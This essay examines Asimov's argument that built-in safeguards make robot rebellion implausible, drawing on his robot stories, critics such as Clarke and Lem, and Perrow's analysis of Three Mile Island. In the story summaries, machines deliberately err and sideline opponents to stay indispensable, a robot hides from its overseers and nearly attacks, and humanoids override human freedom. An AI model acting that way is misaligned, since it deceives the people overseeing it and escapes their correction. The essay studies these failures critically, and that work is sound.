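# Asimov's argument from built-in safeguards: does safety engineering make robot rebellion unrealistic?

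## What did Asimov argue?

Isaac Asimov (1920–1992), an American biochemist and science fiction writer, argued that stories in which robots rise up and destroy their makers are unrealistic, because a robot is a machine like any other and engineers routinely build protection into dangerous machines. He was talking about fiction, mostly bad fiction, but the reasoning is easily applied to real machines. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun make similar arguments about artificial intelligence today. Asimov (1964) states the argument most fully, in about a page of the introduction to *The Rest of the Robots*, a collection of his stories.

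### The stories he was tired of

In Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), a young scientist, Victor Frankenstein, brings an artificial man to life and abandons it in horror. Humans reject the creature, and it kills Frankenstein's bride and his best friend in revenge. Frankenstein dies pursuing it.

Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.* was published in 1920 and first staged in 1921. In the play, the firm Rossum's Universal Robots mass-produces artificial workers, and people, with nothing left to strive for, stop having children. The robots revolt, destroy what remains of humanity and take over the world. Clarke (1993) explains in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* that the word "robot" comes from this play and derives from the Czech *robota*, which means forced work.

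American pulp magazines of the 1920s and 1930s reused these endings. Asimov saw the magazines as a teenager in his family's candy store in Brooklyn. *Asimov's Robots Live On Twenty Years After His Death* (Brown, 2012) describes their lurid drawings of robots turning on their creators, usually while threatening a barely dressed woman. By Asimov's account, "robots were created and destroyed their creator" in story after story.

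Asimov objected to more than the repetition. He read the stock plot as another version of the legend of Faust, the scholar who bargains with the devil for knowledge and suffers for it. He traced its revival to the First World War, when poison gas and aerial bombing showed that science could harm humanity. Asimov agreed that knowledge has its dangers, but he thought people should use more knowledge to guard against them rather than retreat from it. His argument about robots therefore began as a defence of science, which partly explains its tone.

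### The Three Laws of Robotics

Asimov wrote his first robot story, "Robbie", in 1939, and the magazine *Super Science Stories* printed it in September 1940. Its robot is a nursemaid that cannot speak and wants only to look after a child. Asimov was not the first to write about a harmless robot. Robohub's *The original "I, Robot" had a Frankenstein complex* (2022) points to Eando Binder, the joint pen name of two brothers, whose series about a robot called Adam Link began in 1939 with a story titled "I, Robot". (Asimov's publisher later reused the title, against his wishes.) *I, Robot by Isaac Asimov* (Gunn, 2021) credits Asimov with adding the idea of safeguards to the robot story. A safeguard is any feature that someone adds to a machine to prevent or limit harm, such as a knife's hilt or a rule that a company trains into an AI model.

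His robots' safeguards are the Three Laws of Robotics. In substance they run:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey the orders that human beings give it, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, so long as this breaks neither the First Law nor the Second.

Each law applies only when it doesn't conflict with the ones above it. A robot will therefore let someone dismantle it if ordered to, but will refuse an order to hurt somebody.

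The laws came out of a conversation on 23 December 1940 between Asimov and John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science-Fiction*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* entry records that Asimov credited Campbell with formulating all three, while Campbell thought they were already implicit in Asimov's early stories. The First Law appeared alone in "Liar!" (May 1941), and all three first appeared together in "Runaround" (March 1942).

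Campbell's account separates the general idea of built-in safeguards from the Three Laws themselves, which readers tend to merge. If he was right, Asimov was already assuming that someone would make robots safe before anybody had written down how. The Three Laws are then one example of a safeguard, and showing that their wording has many loopholes does not by itself refute the claim that engineers would install safeguards of some kind.

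Asimov meant the laws "to place in words the basic design of the robot brains". A robot in these stories does not decide whether to follow the First Law, because its makers have built a brain in which harming a person is not an available choice. The laws are supposed to differ in this way from the laws of a country, which anyone can break.

Human characters in the stories often refuse to believe any of this. Asimov called their fear that artificial beings will turn on their makers the Frankenstein complex. He made fun of it early on, in stories where people insist on treating a harmless machine as a deadly one. Later, in a passage quoted on Aberystwyth University's page about the fear of technology, he defined it as "the unreasoning human fear of robots". The word "unreasoning" is contentious, because calling a fear a complex diagnoses the person who has it, and that is fair only if the fear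 has no good grounds. The 1964 argument is about whether it has any.

### The argument in four steps

Asimov did not number his steps, and he began with the hilts and banisters, but the steps are easy to pick out of Asimov's text. Put in logical order, they run:

1. A robot is an artefact. Building one trespasses on God's territory no more, and no less, than building anything else does.
2. Makers put thought into reducing the danger of every artefact. Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters, electric wiring has insulation, pressure cookers have safety valves.
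3. If robots ever become advanced enough to imitate human thinking, engineers will have designed that thinking, and so they can put safeguards into the mind itself.
4. A robot that turns on its maker for no purpose is therefore implausible.

In the original, the last of these is closer to a vow than a deduction. Asimov wrote that one of his robots would never "turn stupidly on his creator for no purpose" except to act out the punishment of Faust again.

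Hardly anyone would now dispute that a robot is an artefact. This refutes the theological objection that a made mind is a blasphemy which must end in ruin. But the rest of the argument depends on a robot resembling a knife or a staircase in whatever respects make hilts and banisters work, and being an artefact does not establish that resemblance.

Using examples such as hilts and banisters, Asimov argued that thought goes into minimising danger "in every artifact". But people make some artefacts in order to do harm. Asimov himself had discussed poison gas two pages earlier, adding in a footnote that the hydrogen bomb and germ warfare made gas attacks look like mere inconveniences. Weapon makers do add safeguards, but these protect the soldier who handles the weapon, so a gas shell can be perfectly safe for the gunner and still harm people downwind.

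The same gap appears in a 1981 essay, in which Asimov argued that the Three Laws apply to every tool people use. A tool must be safe to use, must do its job as long as this does not harm the user, and must stay intact unless its use or somebody's safety requires its destruction. The tool's version of the First Law protects the person using the tool, whereas the robot's protects every human being, so the two are less alike than they look, even though the parallel makes the Three Laws seem like common sense instead of a novelist's invention. The history of hand tools gives little reason to expect that anyone will meet the robot's much broader requirement.

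Asimov repeated the comparison with ordinary machines for the rest of his career. In a 1980 essay quoted by Brown, he said that a robot should "meet certain safety standards as any other machine should", at least in a sensible technological society. His robots were likeable, he added, "because they couldn't help it". In *The Complete Robot* (1982), he observed that real industrial robots had arrived and that engineers were building safety features into them. This is fair evidence that robot makers try to make their robots safe, but the factory robots of 1982 had no significant thought processes, so their safety features are not evidence about safeguards in a mind.

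A safeguard in a robot's mind differs from Asimov's other examples, the hilt and the banister. A hilt protects the hand but leaves the blade sharp, whereas a safeguard in a robot's thinking would determine what the robot tries to do. If engineers could build one, it would be better than any hilt, because there would be no dangerous tendency to hold back. Asimov supported the idea elsewhere in the same book with a pair of jokes. He wrote that Robbie had no ambition beyond the job its makers had built it for. He asked, "Does an automobile want to fly?" and made the same joke about a light bulb wanting to type letters.

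The jokes rest on an assumption that whoever builds a mind knows how it works and can write into it whatever they like. Asimov's robots have brains of platinum-iridium sponge in which positrons mark out the paths, and he cheerfully told his readers that he did not know how this was done. He even found it embarrassing that posterity might remember him for "the non-existent basis of a non-existent science". Fiction can leave this unexplained, but anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about real machines needs the explanation. In a 2004 essay that Brown reports, Michael Anissimov, then of the Singularity Institute, a think tank concerned with safe AI, objected that turning a set of statements into a mind that follows them is not straightforward. He argued that a robot that does not understand why a law exists might misapply it, and that one that reprograms itself might alter the law along the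 way.

### What he conceded

Asimov gave the main qualifications to his argument on the same page. Right after the pressure cooker example, he wrote that "sometimes the safety achieved is insufficient" because of limits that come from the nature of the universe or the nature of the human mind. "However," he went on, "the effort is there." He wrote that the safety of robots "may not be perfect (what is?)", but that it would be as complete as people could make it.

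Of the two causes, the limits of the human mind weaken his case more. He wants to make a mind safe, but the people designing its safeguards have limited minds themselves, and the safeguards are only as good as their foresight. He also assumes that the makers will do their utmost, since safety "as complete as men can make it" is a higher standard than safety as complete as the budget and delivery date allow.

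Asimov kept these qualifications in his later writing. In his introduction to the anthology *Robots* (Asimov, Greenberg and Waugh, 1989), he recalls that he had grown tired of "unrealistically wicked" robots, and describes machines as things people build with "an attempt at adequate safeguards". This wording leaves open whether the attempt succeeds. In his 1981 essay, he also expressed doubt about the makers. He called the Three Laws "the only way in which rational human beings can deal with robots", but remembered, sadly, that human beings are not always rational.

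### A weak conclusion and a strong one

How much of the argument remains after these concessions depends on what it is supposed to prove, and explaining that requires defining two more terms. An accident is harm that a system causes without anyone, including the machine, intending it. A rebellion is a machine persistently acting against its makers' instructions in pursuit of some aim, whether or not it feels anything.

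An accident can look like a rebellion from the outside. Deseret News (2026) describes a May 2025 video in which an H1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese firm Unitree, appears to attack its handlers. The newspaper counts the episode as a malfunction, which makes it an accident. The robot's limbs were flailing, and there is no sign that it was pursuing a goal.

The weak conclusion is that a purposeless rebellion is bad fiction. Every rebellion has some aim, so "purposeless" here means that nothing in the robot's construction or history accounts for the aim, and the robot turns on its maker only because the author wants a moral. Asimov actually stated this weak conclusion, and his argument supports it well. It requires only that a robot's behaviour have causes in its construction and history, and that the writer supply them, so it holds even without good safeguards.

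Asimov's argument seems to have worked as literary criticism. Waldrop (1987) wrote in *A Question of Responsibility* that, thanks to Asimov, one "almost never reads about robots turning mindlessly on their masters anymore". That is evidence about the habits of writers and editors, not about machines.

The weak conclusion also rules out less than it seems to. It rules out the pulp stories, but not *Frankenstein*. Aberystwyth University stresses that the creature becomes malignant only after its irresponsible maker spurns it; the films made it evil from the start. Čapek's robots also have reasons to rebel. Asimov's standard allows stories about a rebellion that has a cause, even one that begins with a mistake by the engineers.

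The strong conclusion is that catastrophic failure, whether by accident or by rebellion, is implausible. Asimov did not claim this in 1964, and it does not follow from what he did claim. To support it, he would also have had to show how often the safeguards fail and how much harm a single failure can do, and he did neither. If, for illustration, a safeguard works in 99,999 of every 100,000 robots, then it does not work in ten robots out of a million. Whether ten is tolerable depends on what one robot can do. A pressure cooker with a jammed valve injures whoever is in the kitchen. When Asimov asks "what is?" he invites the reader to think of an unsafe robot as one more imperfect appliance, but he gives no reason why the damage should stay that small.

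Asimov sometimes leaned towards the stronger view, that safeguards rule out harm altogether. He described the robots in his earliest comic stories as incapable of harming anyone, and he attributed the disappearance of rebellious robots from the better magazines to the First Law, which such robots would violate. Both remarks are about fiction, where the author decides whether the safeguards hold. In the real world, if safeguards may be imperfect, some fear of robots is reasonable, and only the unreasonable fear can fairly be called the Frankenstein complex.

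Later retellings have tended to leave out Asimov's concessions. Gunn summarises him as saying only that nothing is built without safeguards and that robots would have them too. Aberystwyth University quotes the passage about hilts and banisters, but after the words about minimising danger, an ellipsis replaces the sentence in which Asimov admits that the safety is sometimes insufficient.

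## Do Asimov's own stories support the argument?

Most of Asimov's robot stories are about the Three Laws going wrong, which is a problem for anyone who cites him as proof that built-in safeguards work, as his critics have often pointed out. The stories are still somewhat useful as evidence. Asimov wrote down a safety rule, imagined machines that cannot knowingly break it, and spent more than forty years inventing situations in which it leads to trouble. Engineers do much the same when they test a design on paper, so it is fair to ask of each story which safeguard failed and why.

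### A robot that runs in circles

In "Runaround," two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, send a robot called Speedy to a pool to fetch the selenium they need to stay alive. Speedy does not come back, and they find it circling the pool as if drunk.

This should not happen under the Laws as written, because the Second Law (obey) outranks the Third (protect yourself), so a robot ordered to go somewhere dangerous should go. But Speedy's brain gives each Law a strength, which Asimov calls a potential, and follows the stronger one rather than the higher-ranked one. Speedy is an expensive model, so the manufacturer has strengthened its Third Law. Donovan gave the order casually, so the Second Law's potential is weak.

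The pull of the order is the same everywhere, while the push of the danger grows as Speedy nears the pool. At one distance the two are equal. If Speedy moves closer, the push drives it back out, and if it moves away, the pull draws it back in. Speedy therefore stays on a circle around the pool at that distance.

De Cooman and Petit (2023) point out in *Asimov for Lawmakers* that Asimov chose to introduce the Three Laws in a story about failure. The failure is believable. The company had changed the robot's safeguard from the one in the handbook for a good reason, to protect its investment, and the engineers forgot about the change when they gave the order. Powell solves the problem by walking out into the deadly sunlight, because the First Law, which is far stronger than the other two, then makes Speedy run to save him.

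### A First Law with a clause missing

In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), researchers on a space station work near gamma radiation, which harms people only after long exposure but destroys a robot's brain at once. The robots keep rushing in to save people who are in no real danger. Orders to stay put have no effect, because the First Law outranks the Second. The researchers therefore obtain a few robots whose First Law lacks the clause that forbids letting humans come to harm.

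Clarke explains why this seemingly small change undermines the rest of the law. A robot may drop a weight above somebody's head if it knows it can catch the weight in time, because dropping it does no harm as long as the robot intends to catch it. Once the weight is falling, however, nothing obliges the robot to catch it.

An irritated researcher then tells one of the modified robots, Nestor 10, to go and lose itself. It obeys by hiding among 62 identical-looking unmodified robots. The manufacturer doesn't want to destroy 63 expensive machines, so its robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, has to find the right one. She drops a weight towards a man, and all 63 robots run to save him, because Nestor 10 is copying the others. She then puts electric cables in their way that the robots believe are deadly, and none of them moves. They explain that they would have died without saving him, and could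 then have helped nobody else. Finally she warns them of lethal gamma rays but uses harmless infrared instead. Only Nestor 10, which has learned on the station to tell the two apart, gets up. It nearly attacks her before her colleagues destroy it.

Earlier in the story, Calvin gives an explanation that seriously weakens Asimov's argument. She says robots are superior to human beings and resent taking orders from them. "What makes him slavish, then? Only the First Law!" If she is right, Asimov's joke about the automobile does not apply to his own robots, because they do have a dangerous tendency and the First Law guards against it, as a banister guards against a fall.

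De Cooman and Petit would give such passages little weight, because the passages treat robots as living beings and the science of artificial consciousness has always been contentious. That seems reasonable, although Asimov returned to the idea forty years later. In "Robot Dreams" (1986), an experimental brain design gives a robot called Elvex an unconscious layer that the Three Laws may not control. Elvex dreams of a world where the only law is that a robot must protect its own existence, and Calvin destroys the robot. In any case, the problem with the falling weight doesn't depend on resentment, because any machine that followed the shortened law literally would have the same gap.

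### Harm that no robot knows about

In The Naked Sun (1957), a murder mystery set on a planet full of robots, someone orders a robot to pour poison into a glass, supposedly for an experiment, and another robot then hands the glass to a person to drink. The first robot does not know that anyone will drink from the glass, and the second does not know that it contains poison, so both have obeyed the First Law as far as they can tell. A detective concludes that roboticists leave out a qualification when they state the law, which only forbids a robot to do what it knows will harm a human being. Anyone who can divide a crime into steps that look harmless can therefore use robots to commit it. A roboticist in the novel plans to do this on a larger scale, with robot-brained warships that would attack crewed ships because they believe them to be empty.

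In *Robots and Empire* (1985), the protection the Laws give depends on how robots define "human". The inhabitants of the planet Solaria have left behind robots that recognise people as human only if they speak with the local accent, and the robots attack visitors who do not. Clarke notes that a designer could use skin colour or height in the same way. A character in the novel concludes that the Laws "might be whatever those who design robots define them to be". The Solarian robots resemble the gas shell that is safe for the gunner, because their makers considered only their own safety.

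### Machines that protect people too well

In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), giant computers called the Machines run the world economy. According to Deseret News, famine and unemployment have ended and people trust the Machines, which then start to make mistakes. Calvin works out that the mistakes are deliberate. The Machines have concluded that humanity would suffer without them, so they arrange small losses that push their opponents out of positions of influence. They also have an interest in looking fallible because, on Clarke's reading, the errors encourage people to believe that humans still have a role to play.

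No safeguard has clearly failed here. Nobody suffers more than slight harm, and the First Law is working. But the First Law outranks the Second, so a machine that considers itself indispensable has grounds to ignore an order to step aside. Calvin admits that people can no longer understand the machines they built, and she thinks the result is wonderful.

Asimov later turned the Machines' reasoning into an explicit rule, the Zeroth Law, which puts the good of humanity above the safety of any individual. A character in *Robots and Empire* objects that the First Law deals with "specific individuals and certainties", while the new one deals with "vague groups and probabilities". The novel's ending supports the objection. A robot allows a plot that will slowly make the Earth radioactive, because it judges that this will drive people to settle the galaxy, but it is destroyed by its doubt about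 whether it is right.

The American writer Jack Williamson had taken a much darker view of the same idea in "With Folded Hands" (1947). His robots, the humanoids, exist to serve and obey people and to guard them from harm. They forbid driving and most other activities because they consider them too dangerous. When people become unhappy about this, the humanoids operate on their brains. Their inventor feared that somebody would misuse them, so he made it impossible for anyone to change their instructions. When he realises what he has done and tries to stop them, his own safeguard prevents him.

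Asimov and Williamson give their machines nearly the same rule, and the machines never disobey it. Calvin is content with the result while Williamson's characters are horrified, mainly because they disagree about whether losing one's freedom counts as harm. The instruction to prevent harm does not answer that question, so someone would have to answer it before building the machine.

### The engineers in R.U.R.

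Čapek's robots do not have the Three Laws, but they do have a safeguard of the type Asimov recommended in 1964, one that is part of the design of the mind. In the English version of the play, Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), the factory's general manager, Harry Domin, explains that an engineer called young Rossum left out of the robots everything that a worker doesn't need. A person plays the piano and feels happy, whereas a working machine must do neither. Domin compares making robots to making petrol engines. Asimov contrasted his own robots, as the products of engineers, with the creations of blasphemers, but Čapek had already written a play about a robot company run by engineers. (He also gave it an old Rossum, who wanted to replace God. Young Rossum locked him in a laboratory.)

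The safeguard lasts until Dr Gall, the head of the physiological department, secretly alters the robots' formula. He does this for Helena, who marries Domin and wants the robots to be more like people. Gall also experiments with giving robots a sense of pain, because a robot that feels nothing will crush its fingers in a machine without noticing. Pain is itself a safeguard, in the spirit of the Third Law. The synopsis printed with the play attributes the revolt to the secret alteration and doesn't mention pain.

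According to the same synopsis, Gall partially humanised only a few hundred robots, out of the hundreds of thousands or even millions that the factory had made. Those few hundred became ringleaders. People had already used robots as soldiers, and robots far outnumbered people, so the revolt was easy. With household appliances such as pressure cookers, a fault in one doesn't spread to the others, so the harm stays roughly proportional to the number of faulty ones. A very small failure rate is much less comforting for Čapek's robots, which can persuade each other to rebel.

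### What the critics make of it

Clarke, an Australian information systems consultant, reads Asimov's fiction as a long thought experiment about controlling machines with rules. Many of the problems he lists come from ordinary words. In "Risk" (1955), someone tells a robot to pull a control bar "firmly", and it pulls hard enough to bend the bar and ruin the test. In "Liar!", a robot that can read minds tells people what they want to hear, because hurting them with the truth would break the First Law.

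Clearer wording would not solve every problem. Almost anything a robot does carries some risk to somebody, so it has to weigh one harm against another. Robbie knocks the breath out of a little girl while snatching her from the path of a tractor. Nobody would want it to do otherwise, but the First Law as written doesn't mention weighing harms. Two people may also give a robot contradictory orders of equal force. In the later novels, this can freeze the robot's brain unless its designers have taught it to choose at random. Clarke adds a case that Asimov seems not to have considered. An intruder can disable a robot guard by ordering it to do nothing until someone calls its name, if the guard must obey such an order.

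Clarke tries to repair the Laws by writing down rules that are implicit in the stories. One forbids a robot to act unless the Laws govern its actions, and another forbids it to help build a robot that is free of them. He also adds rules for robots that supervise other robots. He admits that the longer list would still not always produce the right behaviour, and that the extra complexity would create new problems. He concludes that the stories disprove Asimov's initial idea that a set of rules can reliably constrain robots. The stories do support his claim that the Laws have gaps, but they cannot settle whether rules are reliable, because they cannot show how often the rules would fail.

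The Polish science fiction writer Stanisław Lem raised a more basic objection in his essay "Robots in Science Fiction" (1970). He argued that the Laws give a false picture of what is technically possible, because an intelligent being can change its own programme. If so, Asimov's plan to combine intelligence with built-in safeguards may seem contradictory. But that does not follow, because a mind may be able to change one of its aims and still have no reason to do so. Lem's point does show that engineers have to make sure the aim lasts after they install it.

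Zebrowski (2021), in *Artificial Instinct*, argues that researchers in AI ethics should have started from Lem's fiction instead of Asimov's. Asimov's Laws come up constantly in the field. *Moral Machines*, a standard textbook from 2009, spends at least eighteen pages on them, and Zebrowski counts thirteen mentions across nine chapters of a 2012 anthology. Many of these authors mention the Laws only to dismiss them, but Zebrowski thinks the habit has still narrowed the discussion to which rules to program.

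Lem's robots go wrong in more human ways. In "Trurl's Machine", a computer insists that two plus two is seven, tears itself out of its foundations and hunts the inventor who built it. This is almost exactly the plot Asimov was tired of, except that the machine has a motive, which is fury at being told it is wrong. Zebrowski takes the comic story seriously, arguing that human failings are mostly by-products of how human minds work, so anyone who builds a human-like mind should expect to get them too. That is a problem for Asimov, who assumed that engineers could imitate human thinking and leave out whatever was dangerous. It is less of a problem for builders who aim at a quite different type of mind, as Lem himself recommended in his story "Upside-Down Evolution".

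Robin Murphy and David Woods, who study how people and robots work together, raised a more practical objection in 2009. The First Law makes the robot responsible for safety, but legally a robot is a product, and its owner or manufacturer is responsible for what it does. They proposed replacing it with a law for people, which forbids anyone to deploy a robot unless the robot and the humans working with it, as a team, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Their second law requires a robot to respond to people in a way that fits their roles. Their third requires it to be able to protect itself, provided that it can hand over control smoothly.

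This fits the stories surprisingly well, because a person usually made the decisive mistake. Speedy's manufacturer changed a safeguard that the crew then forgot about, and the researchers on the space station removed a clause they did not understand. Better professional standards might have prevented both mistakes. The Machines had met every standard anyone thought to set, so it is less clear how better standards would have helped with them.

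Lawmakers have viewed the Laws more favorably than critics have. The legal scholars De Cooman and Petit report that the European Parliament referred to the Three Laws in a 2017 resolution on robotics, and that a French member of parliament proposed in 2020 to put them in the preamble of the French constitution. They find this strange, given what happens in the stories. As they read him, Asimov thought it inevitable that people would build rules into machines and that these rules would sometimes fail, so a society would still need experts to handle the failures and ordinary laws to handle the moral questions.

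### Did the plots simply need loopholes?

Asimov's defenders can reply that a robot that does its job properly doesn't make much of a story. Asimov said that there was "just enough ambiguity in the Three Laws" to supply the conflicts he needed, and that to his great relief he could always find a new angle in their 61 words. The share of robots that go wrong in his books is therefore no guide to the share that go wrong in the world he imagined, let alone in the real one.

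The reply is correct about frequency, but the loopholes are real whatever Asimov's motive for finding them. He was an intelligent man with a strong incentive to find gaps in three short rules, and he never ran out of them. Anyone who relies on similar rules should expect other people with strong incentives, such as the poisoner in The Naked Sun, to find gaps as well.

His defenders can also point out that the characters usually repair the damage. Powell rescues Speedy and Calvin catches Nestor 10. In "Catch That Rabbit" (1944), a robot that controls six others misbehaves in emergencies, and Powell and Donovan realise that it cannot direct all six at once and needs fewer. De Cooman and Petit think one of the main lessons of the stories is that the safeguards fail and experts with common sense put things right. This is probably the best defence of Asimov's position, since he had conceded that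 safeguards would be imperfect.

But the repairs depend on circumstances that Asimov arranged. His robots mostly work in space, in small numbers, supervised by specialists. In "…That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), a character at the manufacturer says that there had been "no children, no idiots, no criminals" among the people who dealt with the robots, and that thoughtless orders had done damage even so. The company leases its robots rather than selling them, so it can withdraw an old model after 25 years at most. Where robots have spread further, the failures tend to go unrepaired. Nobody corrects the Machines or saves the Earth from radiation. Asimov also needed the repairs for his endings, so a reader who discounts the failures as plot devices should discount the repairs too.

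According to De Cooman and Petit, the critic Gorman Beauchamp argued in 1980 that Asimov ended up strengthening the fear he wanted to cure. His subtler plots gave readers new reasons to fear robots that have safeguards. This is a little unfair to Asimov as a writer, since engineers also improve safeguards by finding out how they might fail.

An invented case can refute the claim that a rule covers everything, just as a counterexample can in mathematics, but only if it follows from the rule itself rather than from an imaginary property of the machine. The poisoned glass passes this test because it would work with any two machines that each knew only half of the plan. Speedy's circle is weaker evidence because it relies on potentials in a positronic brain, which nobody has. Neither story can show how often robots would do such work without hurting anyone. Judging whether catastrophic failure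 is plausible requires that figure, or something like it, from machines that people have built and used.

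## Why do machines with safety devices still have disasters?

Asimov's list of safeguards includes the safety valve on a pressure cooker. The nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had a valve that did the same job. On 28 March 1979 the valve opened as designed but failed to close, and within hours about half of the reactor's core had melted. Nobody died, but the clean-up took more than a decade and cost about a billion dollars.

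A cook can hear a jammed valve hissing, but the operators at Three Mile Island took more than two hours to realise that one of theirs was stuck open, despite a control room full of instruments. The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded that some machines are bound to have accidents like this one, however many safeguards engineers add. If he was right, we can take little comfort from Asimov's assurance that robots would be as safe as people can make them.

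### Three Mile Island, minute by minute

A reactor of this type pumps water through its core at a pressure high enough to keep the water liquid. In the steam generators, this hot water boils a separate supply of water, and the steam turns the turbine. The core needs cooling even after the nuclear reaction stops, because the fuel still gives off heat. The pressuriser, a tank connected to the core's water circuit, holds water under a cushion of steam, and the relief valve sits above the steam. No instrument measured how much water covered the core, so the operators judged it from the water level in the pressuriser.

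*The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the report of the official inquiry by the President's Commission, puts the start of the accident at 36 seconds past four in the morning, when the plant was running at 97 per cent of full power and the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, attributes this to a faulty valve that probably let water into the wrong part of the plant. The staff had noticed the fault before and tried to fix it. Two seconds after the pumps stopped, the safety system shut down the turbine and the generator.

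The water around the core had nothing to carry its heat away, so it grew hotter and its pressure rose. After about three seconds the relief valve opened, and after eight the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the nuclear reaction. So far every safeguard had worked. After thirteen seconds the pressure had fallen enough for the relief valve to close. The control system cut the power holding it open, but the valve stuck. A lamp went out in the control room, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

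The lamp was a safeguard too. The company installed it after the same valve had failed at this reactor and operators had no easy way to see whether it was open. But the lamp was a cheap indicator that showed only whether the control system had sent the valve a signal to open or close.

Meanwhile the emergency pumps had started, and an operator saw them running. But no water was reaching the steam generators, because workers had closed a valve on each of the two supply lines for a routine test and nobody had reopened them. Two lights on the panel correctly showed that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag hung over one light, and nobody has explained why the operators missed the other. After eight minutes someone noticed and opened the valves. The delay probably made little difference to the damage, but it distracted the operators when they most needed to concentrate.

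After about two minutes, low pressure in the reactor automatically started the high-pressure injection pumps, which force water into the core in an emergency. If the operators had left these pumps alone, the accident would probably have been minor. But the water level in the pressuriser was rising, and they had learned in training never to let that tank fill completely. A full tank has no cushion of steam, so a surge in pressure can damage the pipes. Within a few minutes, the operators shut down one pump and throttled the other.

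The water level in the pressuriser was rising because of the leak. Steam and water were escaping through the open valve at the top, and as the pressure fell, the water around the core began to boil. The steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the gauge showed plenty of water there while the water covering the core was falling. An official of Babcock and Wilcox, the firm that built the reactor, later called the readings "a mysterious performance", but still blamed the operators.

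Other clues had innocent explanations. The drain pipe below the relief valve was hot, as it would be if steam were escaping, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, so the pipe was always hot. So many alarms were sounding that the operators had to turn some off. The computer that printed out readings jammed, and at one point it was an hour and a half behind.

The main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping a mixture of water and steam. To protect them from damage, the operators turned off two after 73 minutes and the other two after 100, and the top of the core was soon above the water. Two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve stuck, someone closed a second valve behind it. By then the overheated fuel had begun to produce hydrogen, which burned inside the reactor building that afternoon and made the pressure jump. "We kind of wrote it off at the time as possibly instrument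 malfunction," an operator testified, and this was a plausible guess because several instruments were malfunctioning that day.

The thick concrete building around the reactor kept most of the radioactive material in, which is the main reason the accident hurt so few people. But two of the other safeguards caused much of the damage. The lamp led the operators to believe that a valve was closed when it was open, and the rule against filling the pressuriser led them to turn off the cooling. In both cases, they would have been better off without the safeguard.

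The President's Commission blamed many people but mainly the operators, who it thought should have realised that the reactor was losing coolant. Consultants to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission traced the same mistakes to poor equipment design, confusing displays, bad procedures and inadequate training. The consultants seem to have been closer to the truth, because operators at another plant had made the same mistake with the same pumps eighteen months earlier. That suggests the controls were more to blame than the people using them.

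### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that some accidents arise from a system's structure, when small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, rather than from a bad part or a careless worker. He called these accidents "normal" because they are a property of the system, not because they are frequent.

Two features of a system make these accidents likely. The first is interactive complexity, the degree to which its parts can affect one another in unplanned and hidden ways. For example, a leak at the top of one tank made the water in it rise, when people would expect a leak to lower it. The second is tight coupling, a lack of slack or time between steps, so that one failure spreads before anyone can intervene. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, while those in other firms' designs took 15 or 30, which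 gave operators more time to think.

In his 1981 article Perrow treated the two features as nearly the same thing. The book separates them and uses them as the two sides of a grid:

| | Linear interactions (failures follow a visible, expected sequence) | Complex interactions (failures combine in hidden ways) |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
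| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines | Universities, research firms |

When a dam breaks, nobody can stop the water, but engineers understand how dams break and can inspect for it. If a machine on an assembly line fails, workers see the half-finished goods piling up and stop the line. People at a university make decisions that affect one another in odd ways, but they almost always have weeks to sort out the results. Operators of systems in the top right-hand cell face a failure they don't understand and have no time to work it out.

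Perrow argues that engineers can't design such accidents away. No part is perfect, and making every part as good as possible would cost too much, so some parts will be out of order at any time. Operators testified that the plant had one or two thousand valves and that they would sometimes find one or two in the wrong position for no good reason. Designers can prepare for each fault separately, but a thousand valves make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Nearly all of these are harmless, and engineers can rule out whole classes of them at once, but they can't be sure they have found every dangerous combination. The nuclear industry trained its operators mostly for accidents with a single main cause, because it had no way of training them for combinations that nobody had thought of.

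Better instructions may not help much either. After the accident, Babcock and Wilcox told operators to keep the injection pumps running. Several months later, following this advice proved dangerous at another plant, and the firm returned to roughly its old instructions. Either set of instructions could be dangerous, and operators had to decide which danger they faced before they had the information to tell.

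Organisation is also a problem. In a tightly coupled system, everyone must follow set procedures immediately, which requires central control. In a complex system, the people on the spot must use their own judgement when something unexpected happens. Perrow thought that no organisation could fully do both. Researchers have disputed this by pointing to high reliability organisations, which run hazardous systems for long periods with very few serious accidents.

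Perrow knew that owners would dislike calling an accident "normal", because accepting the label means admitting that their plant may have the same sort of accident again. They prefer to call an accident unique, like an earthquake, or discrete, meaning that one thing went wrong and they have now fixed it. Two months after Three Mile Island, Babcock and Wilcox described the accident as discrete at a press conference, saying that one valve had stuck and the operators had not followed the correct procedure.

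### When the safeguard is the cause

Perrow challenges Asimov most directly by claiming that safety devices themselves add complexity. Each one is another part that can fail, leak, give a false reading or affect the parts around it. Three Mile Island had a backup system for cooling the reactor, but the staff did not use it because they feared it would leak radioactive liquid. They vented radioactive gas instead.

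The book's simplest example is Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit cooled by liquid sodium. Its designers worried that melted fuel might collect at the bottom of the vessel and start a new nuclear reaction, so late in the project they fitted zirconium plates there to make it spread out. On 5 October 1966, a plate that had come loose blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core, and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt, but the engineers needed more than a year to find and remove the plate.

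The plate caused the event whose effects it was meant to limit, so Fermi 1 shows that a safeguard can do harm. It is weaker evidence for the rest of Perrow's theory, because a single part broke off and blocked a pipe, which is close to what he calls a discrete accident. A designer can prevent a repeat by fastening the plate better or leaving it out.

A new safeguard makes a machine safer overall only if it removes more danger than it adds. Perrow's examples show that safeguards can add danger. They don't show that safeguards usually add more than they remove, and he never claimed this. He wrote that backup systems, good equipment and training all help to prevent accidents. The concrete building at Three Mile Island removed a great deal of danger and added very little. It worked without any information about the state of the reactor, whereas the lamp was useful only if it showed the state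 of the valve correctly.

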